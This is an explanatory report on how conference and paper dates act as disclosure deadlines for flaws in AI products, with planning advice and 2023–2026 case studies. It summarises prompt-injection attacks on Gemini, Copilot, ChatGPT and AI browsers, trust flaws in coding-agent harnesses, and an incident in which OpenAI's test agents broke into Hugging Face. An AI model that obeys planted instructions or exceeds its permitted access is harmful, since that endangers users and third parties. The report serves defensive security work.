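# Conference talks and paper deadlines as disclosure deadlines for AI flaws

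## Why a talk or paper date works as a disclosure deadline

Security researchers who find a flaw in a software product usually tell the company privately and publish later, often at a conference. On 24 January 2025, researchers at the firm Kudelski Security reported a flaw in CodeRabbit, an AI service that reviews programmers' code. Kudelski Security's *How we exploited CodeRabbit* describes how a single pull request (a proposed change to a code base) gave the researchers write access to a million code repositories. The company repaired the flaw within hours, according to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025). The public learned the details that August at the Black Hat USA conference in Las Vegas, more than six months after the repair.

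In what practitioners call coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishes on an agreed or announced date. The days between the report and publication are the disclosure window. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University passes reports between researchers and companies. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, which it publishes, lists the roles in the process as a finder, a reporter (often the same person), a vendor who makes or maintains the product, a deployer who must install the fix, and sometimes a coordinator who mediates.

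Koch, Hartung and colleagues compare ways of disclosing a flaw in *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research*. If the researcher tells the vendor and never publishes, the vendor can ignore the report. If the researcher publishes at once, the vendor has to act, but attackers learn of the flaw while it is still open. A private report with a deadline gives the vendor time but still forces it to act. Most security academics seem to work this way. In a sample of 23 papers from 2018 to 2025, Koch and colleagues found 16 that reported telling every affected party. The sample is small and covers only what authors chose to write down.

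### Where 45 and 90 days come from

The 45-day limit dates from October 2000, when Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, announced that the centre would publish each flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. The rule still applies. In CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the staff explain that they think 45 days is already hard for a large organisation and that a shorter limit would not help. But they also think that researchers who see no responsible route to publication will publish on their own to pressure the vendor into acting. They shorten the window when attackers are already using a flaw and lengthen it when the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system.

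The 90-day figure comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. According to Project Zero (2019), its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors set the date, but many fixes took over six months and some never came. The 90-day deadline was in force by February 2015, when Google added a 14-day grace period after a controversy over unpatched Apple and Microsoft flaws (MacRumors, *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy*, 2015). By July 2025, the team had counted 2,131 flaws under the deadline and had published 95 of them without a patch, so vendors had met the deadline in about 95.5% of cases. These are the team's own figures and there is no control group, but they strongly suggest that vendors were responding to a deadline they believed the team would enforce.

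Both figures may soon look long. On 13 November 2026, Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) announced that Project Zero would publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, with almost no exceptions. That window falls to 60 days from 2 February 2027 and to 30 days from 3 January 2028. Three days after that announcement, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the window for flaws that the AI company reports to other vendors from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. Both documents give much the same reason, which is that AI models now find flaws so quickly that someone else, possibly an attacker, may well find the same flaw during the window.

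Conferences have made no matching change. If a talk is given 180 days after the report, the wait is twice as long as a 90-day window and six times as long as a 30-day window.

### Two kinds of venue

Black Hat and DEF CON are practitioner conferences, attended mostly by people who attack or defend systems for a living. At each, a review board picks talks from proposals. For its London event in December 2026, Black Hat asked for an abstract of 75 to 300 words, a detailed outline and an explanation of what was new in the research, with a full white paper optional. The call closed on 22 July, and the board promised answers by 25 September. The talks are on 9 and 10 December, starting 140 days after the call closed. Black Hat also asks on the submission form whether the work reveals a new vulnerability and, if so, when the speaker told the vendor and whether a patch exists. AI is a regular topic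 at these conferences. Black Hat's *Briefings Tracks* for the Las Vegas event, for example, include one for AI, machine learning and data science, which covers attacks on systems that use AI.

Academic venues review finished papers. The USENIX Security Symposium, a major venue, takes submissions with up to 13 pages of body text, and a programme committee of researchers reviews them over several months. In the second of its two submission cycles for 2026, USENIX took papers until 5 February, gave authors a week in April to answer the reviewers, sent decisions on 14 May and collected final versions by 11 June. It set publication for 12 August, the first day of the symposium and 188 days after the submission deadline.

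A vendor may get less notice of a flaw presented in a talk than of one published in a paper. Researchers already have a paper's main result when they submit it, so a vendor they tell by then has about six months. A conference speaker can keep testing products after the board accepts the talk, and may add a flaw found in the last few weeks to the slides.

### How an event date comes to bind

Nobody at Black Hat or USENIX sets out to give vendors a deadline. It builds up over the months before the event.

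Disclosure starts when the organisers announce the programme. Black Hat (2026) released the line-up for its Las Vegas event on 2 June 2026, 64 days before the first of more than 100 briefings on 5 and 6 August. Black Hat also publishes the abstracts of accepted talks, so anyone can read that a researcher has broken a certain kind of product and roughly how. Experts disagree about how much that helps an attacker. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* advises "Don't tease", because a skilled person who knows that a flaw exists in some feature can often find it unaided. Project Zero thinks that knowing only that a large component has a flaw helps an attacker little. They can both be right, because the risk depends on how much detail is published. A conference abstract has to state the problem, the approach and the findings, so it is closer to the case that worries CERT/CC. Once such an abstract is public,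 withholding the talk no longer keeps the flaw fully secret.

The date of a conference talk is fixed. Black Hat will not postpone its August briefings because a vendor needs two more months, so a speaker who agrees to wait has to cut the material, withdraw, or apply to another event, which may not accept the talk. Academic authors have fewer options once review is well under way. USENIX does not allow withdrawals after the authors' response period has begun, and it embargoes papers on request only until the symposium opens.

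The demand for novelty also discourages speakers from publishing early, even once the vendor has a fix. Black Hat asks applicants to list earlier releases and estimate how much of the material is new, because its audiences "expect research they haven't seen before". A detailed blog post in May can spoil a talk in August. The speaker therefore has a reason to publish at the event rather than before or after it, which may be why a flaw that a vendor fixed in January can stay out of public view until the summer. Academic researchers have less reason to wait. USENIX also judges papers on originality, but it lets authors post preprints, give talks and tell vendors or the public about vulnerabilities during review.

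Finally, a talk or paper date makes the researcher's deadline more credible to the vendor. A researcher who writes "I will publish in 90 days" may be bluffing, and a vendor with a full queue may be tempted to wait and see. Project Zero built its credibility over time by publishing flaws on schedule whether or not a patch existed, and by extending its deadline in only 10 of some 2,100 cases. A graduate student or a two-person consultancy has no such record, but a place on a public programme partly makes up for that, because the vendor can see what the researcher would lose by backing down.

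CERT/CC calls these dates "seemingly inflexible deadlines". There is some flexibility, because speakers can leave out the working exploit or the name of the product. But the date itself is firm, because almost every way of moving it hurts the researcher and does the vendor no harm.

### Unequal windows

When the deadline is an event date, the number of days a vendor gets depends on when it receives the report, whereas a window counted from the report gives every vendor the same number. The calculation below is for a researcher who spoke on the first day of the Las Vegas briefings in 2026.

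| Date of private report | Days until the talk on 5 August | End of a 45-day window | End of a 90-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 185 | 18 March | 2 May |
| 1 May | 96 | 15 June | 30 July |
| 1 July | 35 | 15 August | 29 September |

To give a vendor 90 days, the researcher had to report by 7 May, almost four weeks before the programme came out. A 45-day period required a report by 21 June. If the talk covers the same weakness in six AI assistants, which the researcher tested one after another through the spring, the first vendor gets half a year and the last gets a month for what may be the same repair.

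A fixed window can be as arbitrary as an event date, because neither depends on how hard the flaw is to fix. CERT/CC answers the question of how long is long enough only with "It depends", since complicated flaws take longer, as do cases with many companies in the supply chain. A vendor that receives a report in February and faces a hard repair is better off with an August talk as the deadline than with a 45-day rule, but users may not be if somebody else finds the flaw in April. The fixed window does offer equal treatment and a number that the vendor can plan around before any report arrives.

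Researchers also cause part of the inequality, because they choose when to report a flaw even though they can't choose when they find it. Someone who finds a flaw in February, saves it for the talk and writes to the vendor in July has chosen to give the vendor a 35-day window, and the conference calendar doesn't justify the delay.

### The August cluster

These dates bunch together. According to CERT/CC, Black Hat and DEF CON fall in early August each year, and USENIX Security usually comes right after. The RSA Conference, CanSecWest and Black Hat Asia come earlier in the year, and Black Hat Europe comes in winter. In 2026, Black Hat's Las Vegas briefings ran on 5 and 6 August and USENIX Security opened in Baltimore on 12 August, so a major practitioner event and one of the leading academic ones fell within eight days.

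CERT/CC often sees reports rise a few months before these conferences and advises vendors to prepare for it. Under a fixed window, a burst of reports in May and June would fall due in the order they arrived, but with event dates they all fall due in about the same week, including the last to arrive.

That probably distorts the order of repairs. Project Zero acknowledged that some vendors had put its reports ahead of others that carried no deadline. When the team asked vendors about shorter windows in 2026, Silvanovich heard the same worry: an aggressive deadline would divert resources from more severe flaws to the ones it covered. A conference date probably works the same way. A vendor can fix a flaw due to be presented in August before a worse one whose finder set no deadline. Its staff may be acting sensibly, since only the first flaw is certain to become public that week.

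### What differs for AI products

These disclosure practices developed around software that people install on their own machines, where a patch has to reach millions of users before it protects them. Many AI products instead run on the vendor's servers, so the vendor can fix a flaw for everyone at once, as CodeRabbit did within hours. Outside AI, GitHub patched its hosted site within six hours of a report, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec, but customers who ran GitHub's software on their own servers still had to upgrade. For a flaw in a hosted service, even 30 days is generous, and waiting until August to disclose it mostly benefits the conference talk.

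Weaknesses in a model's behaviour, by contrast, may have no complete fix, however long the vendor has. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page or an email, and the AI system that reads it follows the text as an instruction. A vendor can train the model to resist the wording in the report, or limit what the system may do without asking its user, but a reworded attack may still get through. It can also be hard to tell whether a flaw has been fixed. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero has always struggled to decide this, particularly for code that vendors do not ship to users, and under the new policy the answer no longer affects the publication date. A researcher due to present a prompt injection at an August conference is in much the same position. The vendor can use the weeks before the talk to reduce the damage, but the talk will probably describe an attack that still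 partly works.

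## Planning a vendor report around a Black Hat or DEF CON talk

A researcher who wants to present an AI flaw at a hacker conference has to plan the vendor report around the organisers' proposal deadline and the date of the talk. Black Hat asks applicants about vendor notice but doesn't set a date for it, so the amount of warning a vendor gets is mostly up to the speaker.

### What the organisers ask

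On the form for its London briefings, Black Hat tells applicants presenting a new flaw to describe the affected systems and the possible impact, and to "specify vendor notifications, dates, current status, and whether a patch is available". The next sentence on the form, "Black Hat strongly supports coordinated disclosure", is the closest Black Hat comes to a rule.

The wording barely changes between events. Black Hat's *BlackHat Asia 2025 CFP Preparation* (2024), written for the Singapore event, includes the question "have you disclosed it to the affected vendor(s)?" and a request for the vendor's response and the timeline. Black Hat's *SecTor 2025 CFP Preparation Doc* (2025), for its Toronto conference, has almost the same wording. None of these three forms sets a deadline for telling the vendor or makes a report a condition of applying. An applicant can write "not yet". A reviewer may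 mark the proposal down for that, but the forms state no penalty. The Las Vegas event probably works the same way.

The forms don't cover withdrawal either. Black Hat's *SecTor CFP (Call for Papers)*, for its Toronto event, lets the organisers "rescind an accepted submission without reason" and change speaking times, but includes no procedure for a speaker who wants to pull out. A speaker whose vendor needs more time would have to work that out with the organisers.

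Besides its main stages, DEF CON has villages and communities, groups that run their own rooms and often choose their own speakers. sleestak's *DEF CON 34 Calls for Content are OPEN!* announced separate 2026 calls for villages, communities and contests, with the call for main-stage papers to follow. So a speaker has to check the rules of the particular stage. One community's terms, in MEACS's *Call for Speakers* (2026), are firmer than Black Hat's: "Vulnerability research must follow responsible disclosure." MEACS also rejects material under an active non-disclosure agreement or embargo that the speaker "cannot clear before the event". But the disclosure rule doesn't specify a number of days. MEACS took proposals until 22 July and promised all decisions by 27 July, for an event in early August. A speaker who waited for the decision before writing to a vendor would have given it less than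 two weeks.

### From the finding to the published code

A researcher who is ready to propose a talk about a flaw is also ready to report it to the vendor, though they may want to finish the work before telling anyone. Bishop Fox, a security firm whose staff often speak at Black Hat and DEF CON, advises applicants to confirm that the vulnerability exists but says they don't need the full exploit yet. A vendor can usually start work on the same evidence.

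Black Hat does not publish the detailed outline, so the vendor learns nothing from the proposal, but the reviewers learn almost everything. jericho.blog's *A Look Into the DEF CON CFP Review Board* (2018) counts 16 general reviewers, six special reviewers and two staff members on that year's board, so as many as 24 people could have read about an unpatched flaw. Black Hat's Toronto reviewers work under an agreement with confidentiality rules, which reduces the risk, but it is still hard to defend telling two dozen reviewers about a flaw before telling the company that can fix it. The researcher has also made some commitments by this stage. For its London event, Black Hat wants a list of any blog posts, social media posts or other talks planned beforehand, with the expected level of disclosure in each, and wants to hear of later changes.

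Once a talk is accepted, the speaker is committed to a subject and a date, but most of the content is still open because the slides may not exist yet. The vendor learns nothing about the flaw unless the speaker writes to it.

That changes when the abstract goes online, which can happen much earlier than a speaker expects. For London, Black Hat warns that it may publish accepted talks from 1 August, ten days after the call closes and 130 days before the first briefings. For the 2025 events, it could publish talks scheduled for 1 October in Toronto from 11 June, and talks scheduled for 3 April in Singapore from 1 December. The public then sees the title, the abstract and the speaker's name. The London organisers will also publish three takeaways, and they suggest that one could be a technique the audience can use after the talk. If the talk is about an unpatched flaw, that technique may reveal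 more than anything else on the page.

Applicants can refuse early publication, and the Singapore form gave an embargo as an example of a reason to do so. If they refuse, the London organisers will contact them before publishing anything. Speakers should refuse if the flaw they plan to present is still unfixed. They can ask for a change of wording after publication, but by then other people may have copied the original.

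Press coverage is the next way details can get out before the talk. Black Hat's press release for its 2026 Las Vegas programme listed "AI & Autonomous Threats" among the themes, and a reporter looking for an August story could start there. An interview can easily reveal more than the abstract did. The vendor may then learn about the talk from a journalist asking for comment, which is a bad start to a repair that needs both sides to cooperate. A speaker can decline to discuss details before the event, since they can't be taken back once shared.

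Finalizing the slides is the speaker's last good chance to remove details of the attack. The vendor sees the slides beforehand only if the speaker sends them. Skipping a demonstration on stage doesn't protect anyone if the attack text is in the published file. For its 2026 Singapore event, Black Hat promised to post any materials that speakers supplied by 8 a.m. on the day after the briefings. Some deadlines fall very late. Wall of Sheep (2025), which ran the Packet Hacking Village at DEF CON 33, wanted final abstracts by noon on 30 July, about a week before the conference.

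The write-up and the code can be held back longer than anything else. Black Hat asks applicants about any tool they plan to release, and for Singapore it also asked for the planned release date and licence type. It does not publish the answers, so a vendor that wants to know whether working attack code will come out in August has to ask the speaker. An academic paper may come out even later, because academic committees often do not count a Black Hat talk as prior publication, according to *Blackhat and Human Factors* (2026), a Shostack + Friends Blog post by a member of Black Hat's review board. A vendor that plans around the paper's date may therefore not be ready for the talk.

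### Working back from 5 August 2026

The call for the 2026 Las Vegas briefings closed on 20 March (Shostack + Friends Blog; Moore, 2026, *Red Canary CFP tracker*). Speakers in the line-up Black Hat announced on 2 June must have been told of their acceptance by then. The schedule below counts back from a talk on the first day.

| Date in 2026 | Event or last day to report | Days before the talk |
|---|---|---|
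| 20 March | Proposals close | 138 |
| 7 May | Last day to report for a 90-day window | 90 |
| 2 June | Black Hat announces the line-up | 64 |
| 6 June | Last day to report for a 60-day window | 60 |
| 21 June | Last day to report for a 45-day window | 45 |
| 6 July | Last day to report for a 30-day window | 30 |
| 5 August | First day of briefings | 0 |

A researcher who reported a flaw to the vendor on the day proposals closed gave it 138 days' notice. One who waited until the line-up was public could still give 45 days' notice, but not 90.

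Waiting for acceptance causes the same problem at Black Hat's other events. Applicants for London will hear by 25 September, 75 days before the first talks, but a 90-day window requires reporting by 10 September. For Toronto in 2025, final decisions came in August for talks on 1 October, so a speaker who heard that month had at most 61 days left. Singapore applicants heard in late January or early February, about two months before talks on 3 April. Toronto's reviewers decide on a rolling basis, so some speakers hear sooner, but researchers can't count on an early answer. Anyone who wants to give a vendor 90 days should plan to report before the decision arrives.

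DEF CON's main call for papers leaves vendors less time. For the 2025 event, it closed on 1 May, according to *DEF CON 33*, an events listing on GovEvents. That was a little over three months before the conference, so a speaker who reported a flaw that day would have given the vendor just over 90 days.

The last possible day to report is also a poor target. If the researcher had reported on 7 May and the vendor had taken all 90 days, the fix would have arrived on the morning of the talk, with no time to test it. A report on 16 April would have ended the window on 15 July, leaving three weeks to test the fix and send it back if it failed. That report would still have come almost four weeks after the proposal deadline.

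### When the flaw turns up after acceptance

This schedule assumes that the researcher found the flaw by spring. Many researchers will keep testing after the board accepts the talk, and they may get their most striking result in June or July.

Suppose a speaker with a talk on 5 August finds a new flaw on 15 June and reports it the same day. The vendor gets 51 days before the talk, which is enough for a 45-day window but not a 90-day one, which would end on 13 September. If the speaker finds and reports the flaw on 10 July, the vendor gets only 26 days. A 30-day window would then end on 9 August, four days after the talk, a 45-day window on 24 August and a 90-day window on 8 October.

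The 26 days may be enough for a simple repair to a hosted service, but too few for a product that customers have to update themselves. The speaker can ask the vendor for a realistic repair date, then use it to decide whether to present the flaw in full, describe it without the product's name or the attack text, or leave it out of the talk.

The speaker should usually leave the new flaw out. The board accepted the talk without it, and the speaker can publish it in a blog post when its own disclosure window ends. The decision is harder when the new flaw bypasses the vendor's fix for the old one, because a skilled listener who hears the original attack in detail may find the bypass that evening, even if the speaker never mentions it. The vendor needs a report of the bypass at once, and the speaker may also have to cut details of the original attack.

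### Four choices for the speaker

Researchers have some reason to delay reporting a flaw to the vendor until they have proposed the talk, or even until the board accepts it. A vendor told in March may fix the flaw and announce it in May, and Giuliano, Krotofil and Zanero warn in *Secrets of Submitting to Black Hat* that work publicised before the event could get lower priority. If the flaw is in a hosted service, the fix also stops the live demonstration from working.

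The researcher can solve both problems by asking the vendor to fix the flaw at once but hold its announcement until the talk, and by recording the attack before sending the report. Black Hat asks what will prove to the audience that "your findings hold up", and a dated recording and the vendor's confirmation are good answers. An early report also strengthens the application because the applicant can give dates and patch status. Giuliano and colleagues suggest including CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers for known vulnerabilities, as supporting evidence.

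The stronger reason to report early is that somebody else may find the flaw. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Lang, 2026), an email from a Red Hat engineer to a security mailing list, argues that a language model will give similar results to anyone who asks a similar question, and concludes that flaws found this way "should be considered already publicly known". Three weeks later, Coopersmith (2026) replied on the same list, under the same title, that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several DNS servers, also flooded with reports, seemed to agree. Those maintainers work on open-source software, where anyone can give the code to a model. A hosted assistant with private code is harder to search, so Lang's rule may overstate the risk for some AI products. But a researcher who found a flaw with a model's help in February has little excuse for waiting until the June line-up to report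 it.

It's better for the researcher to tell the vendor in the first report that they have proposed a talk for 5 August, and to give a publication date that holds even if the board rejects the talk. They can then confirm the talk on the day it's accepted. A vendor that agrees to a relaxed repair plan in April and learns of an August talk in July will reasonably feel misled. Some researchers may still prefer to establish the facts first, because a conference date in the opening email can look like a threat and may bring in the vendor's lawyers before its engineers. In March they may also have no date to give.

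Naming the product in a talk's title or abstract helps its users decide whether to attend, but it also helps anyone who wants to find the flaw first. In the AI Village programme for DEF CON 34, "Fooling Coding Agents for Fun and Profit" names only a type of product, while "Zero-Click Backdoors in OpenClaw and a Global Agent Botnet on MoltBook" names an open-source AI agent and a social network for such agents. Anyone who reads the second title learns which products to examine, that the attack needs no click from the victim and that it leaves a way back in.

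Such a title does little harm once the fixes are in place. Before then it narrows an attacker's search considerably, so it is better for a speaker to give only the type of product and add the name later. That works less well when only two or three products of the type exist. Leaving out the name also goes against the advice speakers get about filling seats. Giuliano and colleagues tell applicants that an abstract should "create intrigue" and include selling points, which is close to the teasing that CERT/CC warns against. A speaker can still create interest by describing the consequences of an attack, such as stolen email, without pointing to the feature that allows it.

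Sharing slides in advance lets the vendor correct mistakes, check that its fix covers what the audience will see and prepare a notice for customers. But the vendor may also push for softer conclusions or publish its own version of the story first. A reasonable compromise is to send the technical slides about that vendor's product two or three weeks before the talk, ask for factual corrections by a stated day and keep control of the rest of the talk. If the talk covers several vendors, each should see only its own part until all of them have fixes.

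### How these plans fail

The simplest failure is a report sent days before the talk. The vendor receives its first email in the last week of July, perhaps eight weeks after the abstract went online. It can switch off a feature or warn customers, but it probably can't design and test a proper repair. The speaker can still say on stage that the vendor knew. Black Hat asks applicants for notification dates, which should discourage late reports, but a speaker who finds the flaw after applying has no dates to give on the application.

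A speaker may find it harder to notice that an abstract gives the flaw away, because they already know what the flaw is. They can show the abstract to a colleague who has not seen the research and ask where they would start looking. If the colleague names the right feature, the wording is too specific. After publication, a second researcher reporting the same flaw, or a sudden run of odd requests to the feature in the vendor's logs, may be a sign that the abstract revealed too much. Rewriting it won't help much by then, so the vendor and the speaker should treat the flaw as partly public and schedule the repair earlier.

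A fix can also fail when the researcher retests it because, for example, a reworded prompt injection gets past it. The same model can refuse an attack once and follow it on a later attempt, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that the fix works. The researcher needs to run several versions of the attack, many times each, in every form of the product that the talk will mention. Someone who first does this on 1 August leaves the vendor four days for a second repair. The usual warning sign of a failed fix is that the vendor closes the report without explaining what it changed.

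A disclosure plan is hardest to keep when several vendors have different repair dates. jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026) gives the example of Dirty Frag, a Linux kernel flaw that its handlers meant to keep under embargo, and argues that too many companies ship the kernel for a fully coordinated release to be possible. A talk on one weakness in six AI assistants involves fewer companies, but the first vendor to announce its fix can still expose the other five. An early sign of trouble is that one vendor promises a repair in May, another promises one in September and a third does not reply. The speaker can reduce the risk by reporting to all six on the same day, telling each that other companies are affected and asking them all to withhold the technical details until the talk. If two of the products are still vulnerable in August, leaving out their names gives them little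 protection, because people in the audience will try the attack on every assistant they use.

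## What happened to AI flaws presented at hacker conferences, 2023 to 2026

Few teams that presented AI flaws at Black Hat or DEF CON between 2023 and 2026 have published a full timeline showing when they told the vendor, when the vendor fixed the flaw and when they gave the talk. In the cases with usable dates, the vendor fixed the flaw at least a month before the talk, and usually much earlier. In several other cases, the vendor said the product was working as intended, and the researchers presented the attack anyway.

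### Repairs that came long before the talk

The security firm Check Point has published the most complete record. Its researcher Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, describes three flaws in LangGraph, an open-source framework for building AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. All three were in the part of LangGraph that saves an agent's progress. An attacker could combine two of them to run commands on the server, but only if a team hosted its own copy of LangGraph and let outsiders control a particular search setting. The cloud version sold by LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, did not have the weakness.

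Check Point reported all three flaws on 19 November 2025. LangChain fixed the first in 21 days, and that fix was enough to stop the combined attack. The other two fixes took 93 and 106 days. Porat published the details on 11 June 2026 and presented them with a colleague, Shahar Tal, at Black Hat on 5 August, 259 days after the report.

The talk is very unlikely to have sped up these repairs, because LangChain finished the last one on 5 March, 15 days before Black Hat's call for the Las Vegas briefings closed. Check Point may have mentioned that it hoped to speak, but that would have created much less pressure than a talk already listed on a public programme.

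A strict 90-day window would have put more pressure on LangChain than the conference did. It would have ended on 17 February, when two of the three flaws were still open. LangChain fixed them three and 16 days after that date. By waiting, Check Point avoided disclosing the flaws while LangGraph's users were still exposed to them, but waiting was also risky. Porat writes that many people were examining LangGraph's security that November and December, and that other researchers independently found two of the three flaws.

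CodeRabbit needed only hours for its repair, more than six months before Kudelski Security's talk.

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks on Google's Gemini assistant that hide instructions in ordinary material, such as a calendar invitation. Tom's Hardware reports that the attacks could delete a victim's calendar events, steal emails and control the lights or boiler in a connected home. The researchers told Google in February 2025. Google asked for 90 days, according to The Decoder, but the researchers didn't speak at Black Hat until August, which gave Google roughly twice that long.

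Google used the time to add several defences. Gemini now asks users to confirm sensitive actions, filters suspicious links more strictly and runs a classifier to detect planted instructions. Google described its approach in a blog post that June, but Tom's Hardware could not establish when each defence went live.

Andy Wen of Google told Wired that studying the attack had "directly accelerated" the new defences, according to aggregoctt's *Researchers design “promptware” attack with Google Calendar to turn Gemini evil*. That is decent evidence that the private report sped up the work, but weak evidence that the August date did, because the 90 days Google had asked for explain a June announcement at least as well.

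### Repairs in rounds, and refusals

At Black Hat 2026, Elad Meged of the firm Novee Security presented attacks on the AI coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He had tested them on the vendors' own code repositories with default settings. As *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) points out, this meant the vendors couldn't blame a customer's configuration. The flaws were in the harness, the software around a model that turns its output into commands and decides which ones to allow. In each product, one step marked something as safe and a later step trusted that mark too much.

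OpenAI responded by splitting its workflow into separate jobs that no longer shared a workspace. Google gave its flaw the highest possible severity score, 10.0, and redesigned how its agent decides what to trust. After Anthropic patched one flaw, Meged found a second, and after it patched that, he found a third. He said in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) that he had learned from each patch where to look next. He didn't think the patches were lazy. Anthropic paid him a bounty in every round.

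This makes it hard to say how long Anthropic took. It may have closed all three flaws quickly if each counts separately. But if the real flaw was how the workflow passed trust from one step to the next, as Meged believes, the response time runs from his first report through every round. He complained that paying for each bypass signals to everyone that the matter is closed when the underlying exposure remains.

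All the flaws Meged presented had fixes before Novee published, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026). Novee released its findings in late July but kept the full attack chains for the talk. The press coverage doesn't say when Meged reported the flaws, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies rushed out the last patches before the conference or had them in place since the spring.

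Check Point's talk covered more than LangGraph. Callahan (2026), in *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework*, counts 11 flaws in six frameworks, while the figure given on the Nexus Podcast, which interviewed Tal, is a dozen. Microsoft paid $10,000 for a flaw in its Agent Framework and patched it before the product's general release. Google at first refused to treat a flaw in its Agent Development Kit as a bug, then paid $3,133.70 and issued a partial fix. Callahan's article is a secondary account that relies on reporting in The Register, and it doesn't date either company's response. Callahan also attributes Google's behaviour to a "denial-before-fix" culture among vendors, but one case is weak evidence for that.

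Refusals are most common for flaws presented by Zenity, an Israeli firm that sells security products for AI agents and has spoken at Black Hat three years running. In August 2024 its co-founder Michael Bargury showed how an attacker could turn Microsoft's Copilot assistant against its users, for example to write convincing phishing emails. Microsoft said it was working with Bargury to assess the findings, as Burgess (2024) reported for Wired in *Microsoft's AI Can Be Turned Into an Automated Phishing Machine*.

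A year later Zenity returned with *AgentFlayer*, a set of attacks on ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot products and other business agents that worked without a click from the victim. Ynetnews' *In first, Israeli cybersecurity firm exposes ChatGPT vulnerability* describes one that took over ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI and Microsoft issued patches. Several other vendors declined to do so, saying their products were working as designed.

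In 2026, Zenity presented attacks on AI browsers, which read web pages and act on them for the user. CTech reports that the firm had told Anthropic, Perplexity, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI before it published, and that some companies again issued fixes while others argued that the behaviour was intended. Bargury seems to partly agree with the second group about patching. "This is not a bug we can patch away," he told the press, arguing that these browsers remove a security boundary that older ones relied on.

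A disclosure deadline can do little when a vendor has decided to change nothing, because there is no repair to speed up. The date can still affect customers, who learn in August that the vendor has left them to decide what to do about the flaw.

The table below lists the cases. A blank cell means the published accounts used here give no date. Where an account gives only a month, the number of days is shown as a range that covers every possible date.

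| Product and presenter | Flaw | Reported | Fixed or declined | Talk | Days to fix | Days to talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot (Zenity) | Attacker misdirects the assistant | | | August 2024 | | |
| CodeRabbit (Kudelski Security) | A proposed code change exposes other customers' code | 24 January 2025 | Fixed within hours | 6 or 7 August 2025 | Under 1 | 194–195 |
| Google Gemini (Nassi and colleagues) | Instructions hidden in an invitation | February 2025 | Defences announced June 2025 | 6 or 7 August 2025 | 149 at most | 159–187 |
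| ChatGPT, Copilot and others (Zenity) | Attacks that need no click | | Some fixed, some declined | August 2025 | | |
| LangGraph, SQLite version (Check Point) | Unsafe database search | 19 November 2025 | Fixed 10 December 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 21 | 259 |
| LangGraph, Redis version (Check Point) | Unsafe database search | 19 November 2025 | Fixed 20 February 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 93 | 259 |
| LangGraph, saved data (Check Point) | Unsafe loading of stored data | 19 November 2025 | Fixed 5 March 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 106 | 259 |
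| Microsoft Agent Framework (Check Point) | Unsafe loading of stored data | | Fixed before general release | 5 August 2026 | | |
| Google Agent Development Kit (Check Point) | Tool open to outsiders | | First declined, then partly fixed | 5 August 2026 | | |
| Anthropic's Claude Code (Novee) | Misplaced trust between steps, three flaws | | Fixed in rounds | 5 or 6 August 2026 | | |
| Google's Gemini CLI (Novee) | Restriction not enforced | | Fixed | 5 or 6 August 2026 | | |
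| OpenAI's Codex (Novee) | Misplaced trust between steps | | Fixed | 5 or 6 August 2026 | | |
| AI browsers from several vendors (Zenity) | Hidden text redirects the agent | | Some fixed, some declined | August 2026 | | |

### When organisers or vendors choose the date

In all of these cases, an outside researcher had found a flaw and had a date to present it, and the vendor had to plan its response around that date. Two other events at the same conferences did not follow this pattern.

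In August 2023, DEF CON hosted a public exercise in red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. About 2,200 people spent three days trying to make eight leading language models misbehave. Bajak (2023) wrote in the Associated Press report *Don't expect quick fixes in 'red-teaming' of AI models* that the organisers would not publish the findings until about February 2024. The companies would therefore have the results for about six months before publication.

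In this case, the six-month disclosure period began at the conference. The organisers had arranged the exercise with the companies' cooperation, so vendors had no reason to fear a surprise on stage, and nobody had to negotiate an embargo for each finding. However, people who used those models in the autumn of 2023 couldn't learn what the exercise had found. Six months is also twice the usual 90 days, although the companies received results from thousands of sessions at once, many of them about bias or false statements that no single patch would fix.

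In 2026, two OpenAI staff, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, gave a Black Hat talk about how agents the company was testing had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The talk came 16 or 17 days later. Black Hat's call for papers had closed in March, so the organisers must have accepted the subject late.

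OpenAI had no outside deadline for the talk, because the victim had already made the attack public, but it could choose who explained the incident first. It published its technical report on 26 August, about three weeks after the talk, alongside an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The Black Hat audience had heard OpenAI's account before anyone could compare it with METR's. Other companies running similar tests were probably still better off than if they had heard nothing until late August, since they could check their own systems in the meantime.

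### Whether the date speeds up the fix

Only five of the table's 13 rows have even an approximate date for both the report and the repair, and three of the five come from one report to LangChain. None of those five repairs came in the month before the talk, when we would expect many if conference dates worked as deadlines. LangChain finished 153 days before the talk, CodeRabbit finished more than six months before, and Google announced its defences at least 37 days before.

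The three vendors in Novee's cases may have been working towards a date in early August, since all of them had finished their fixes by late July. But they would also have finished by then if they had fixed everything in April.

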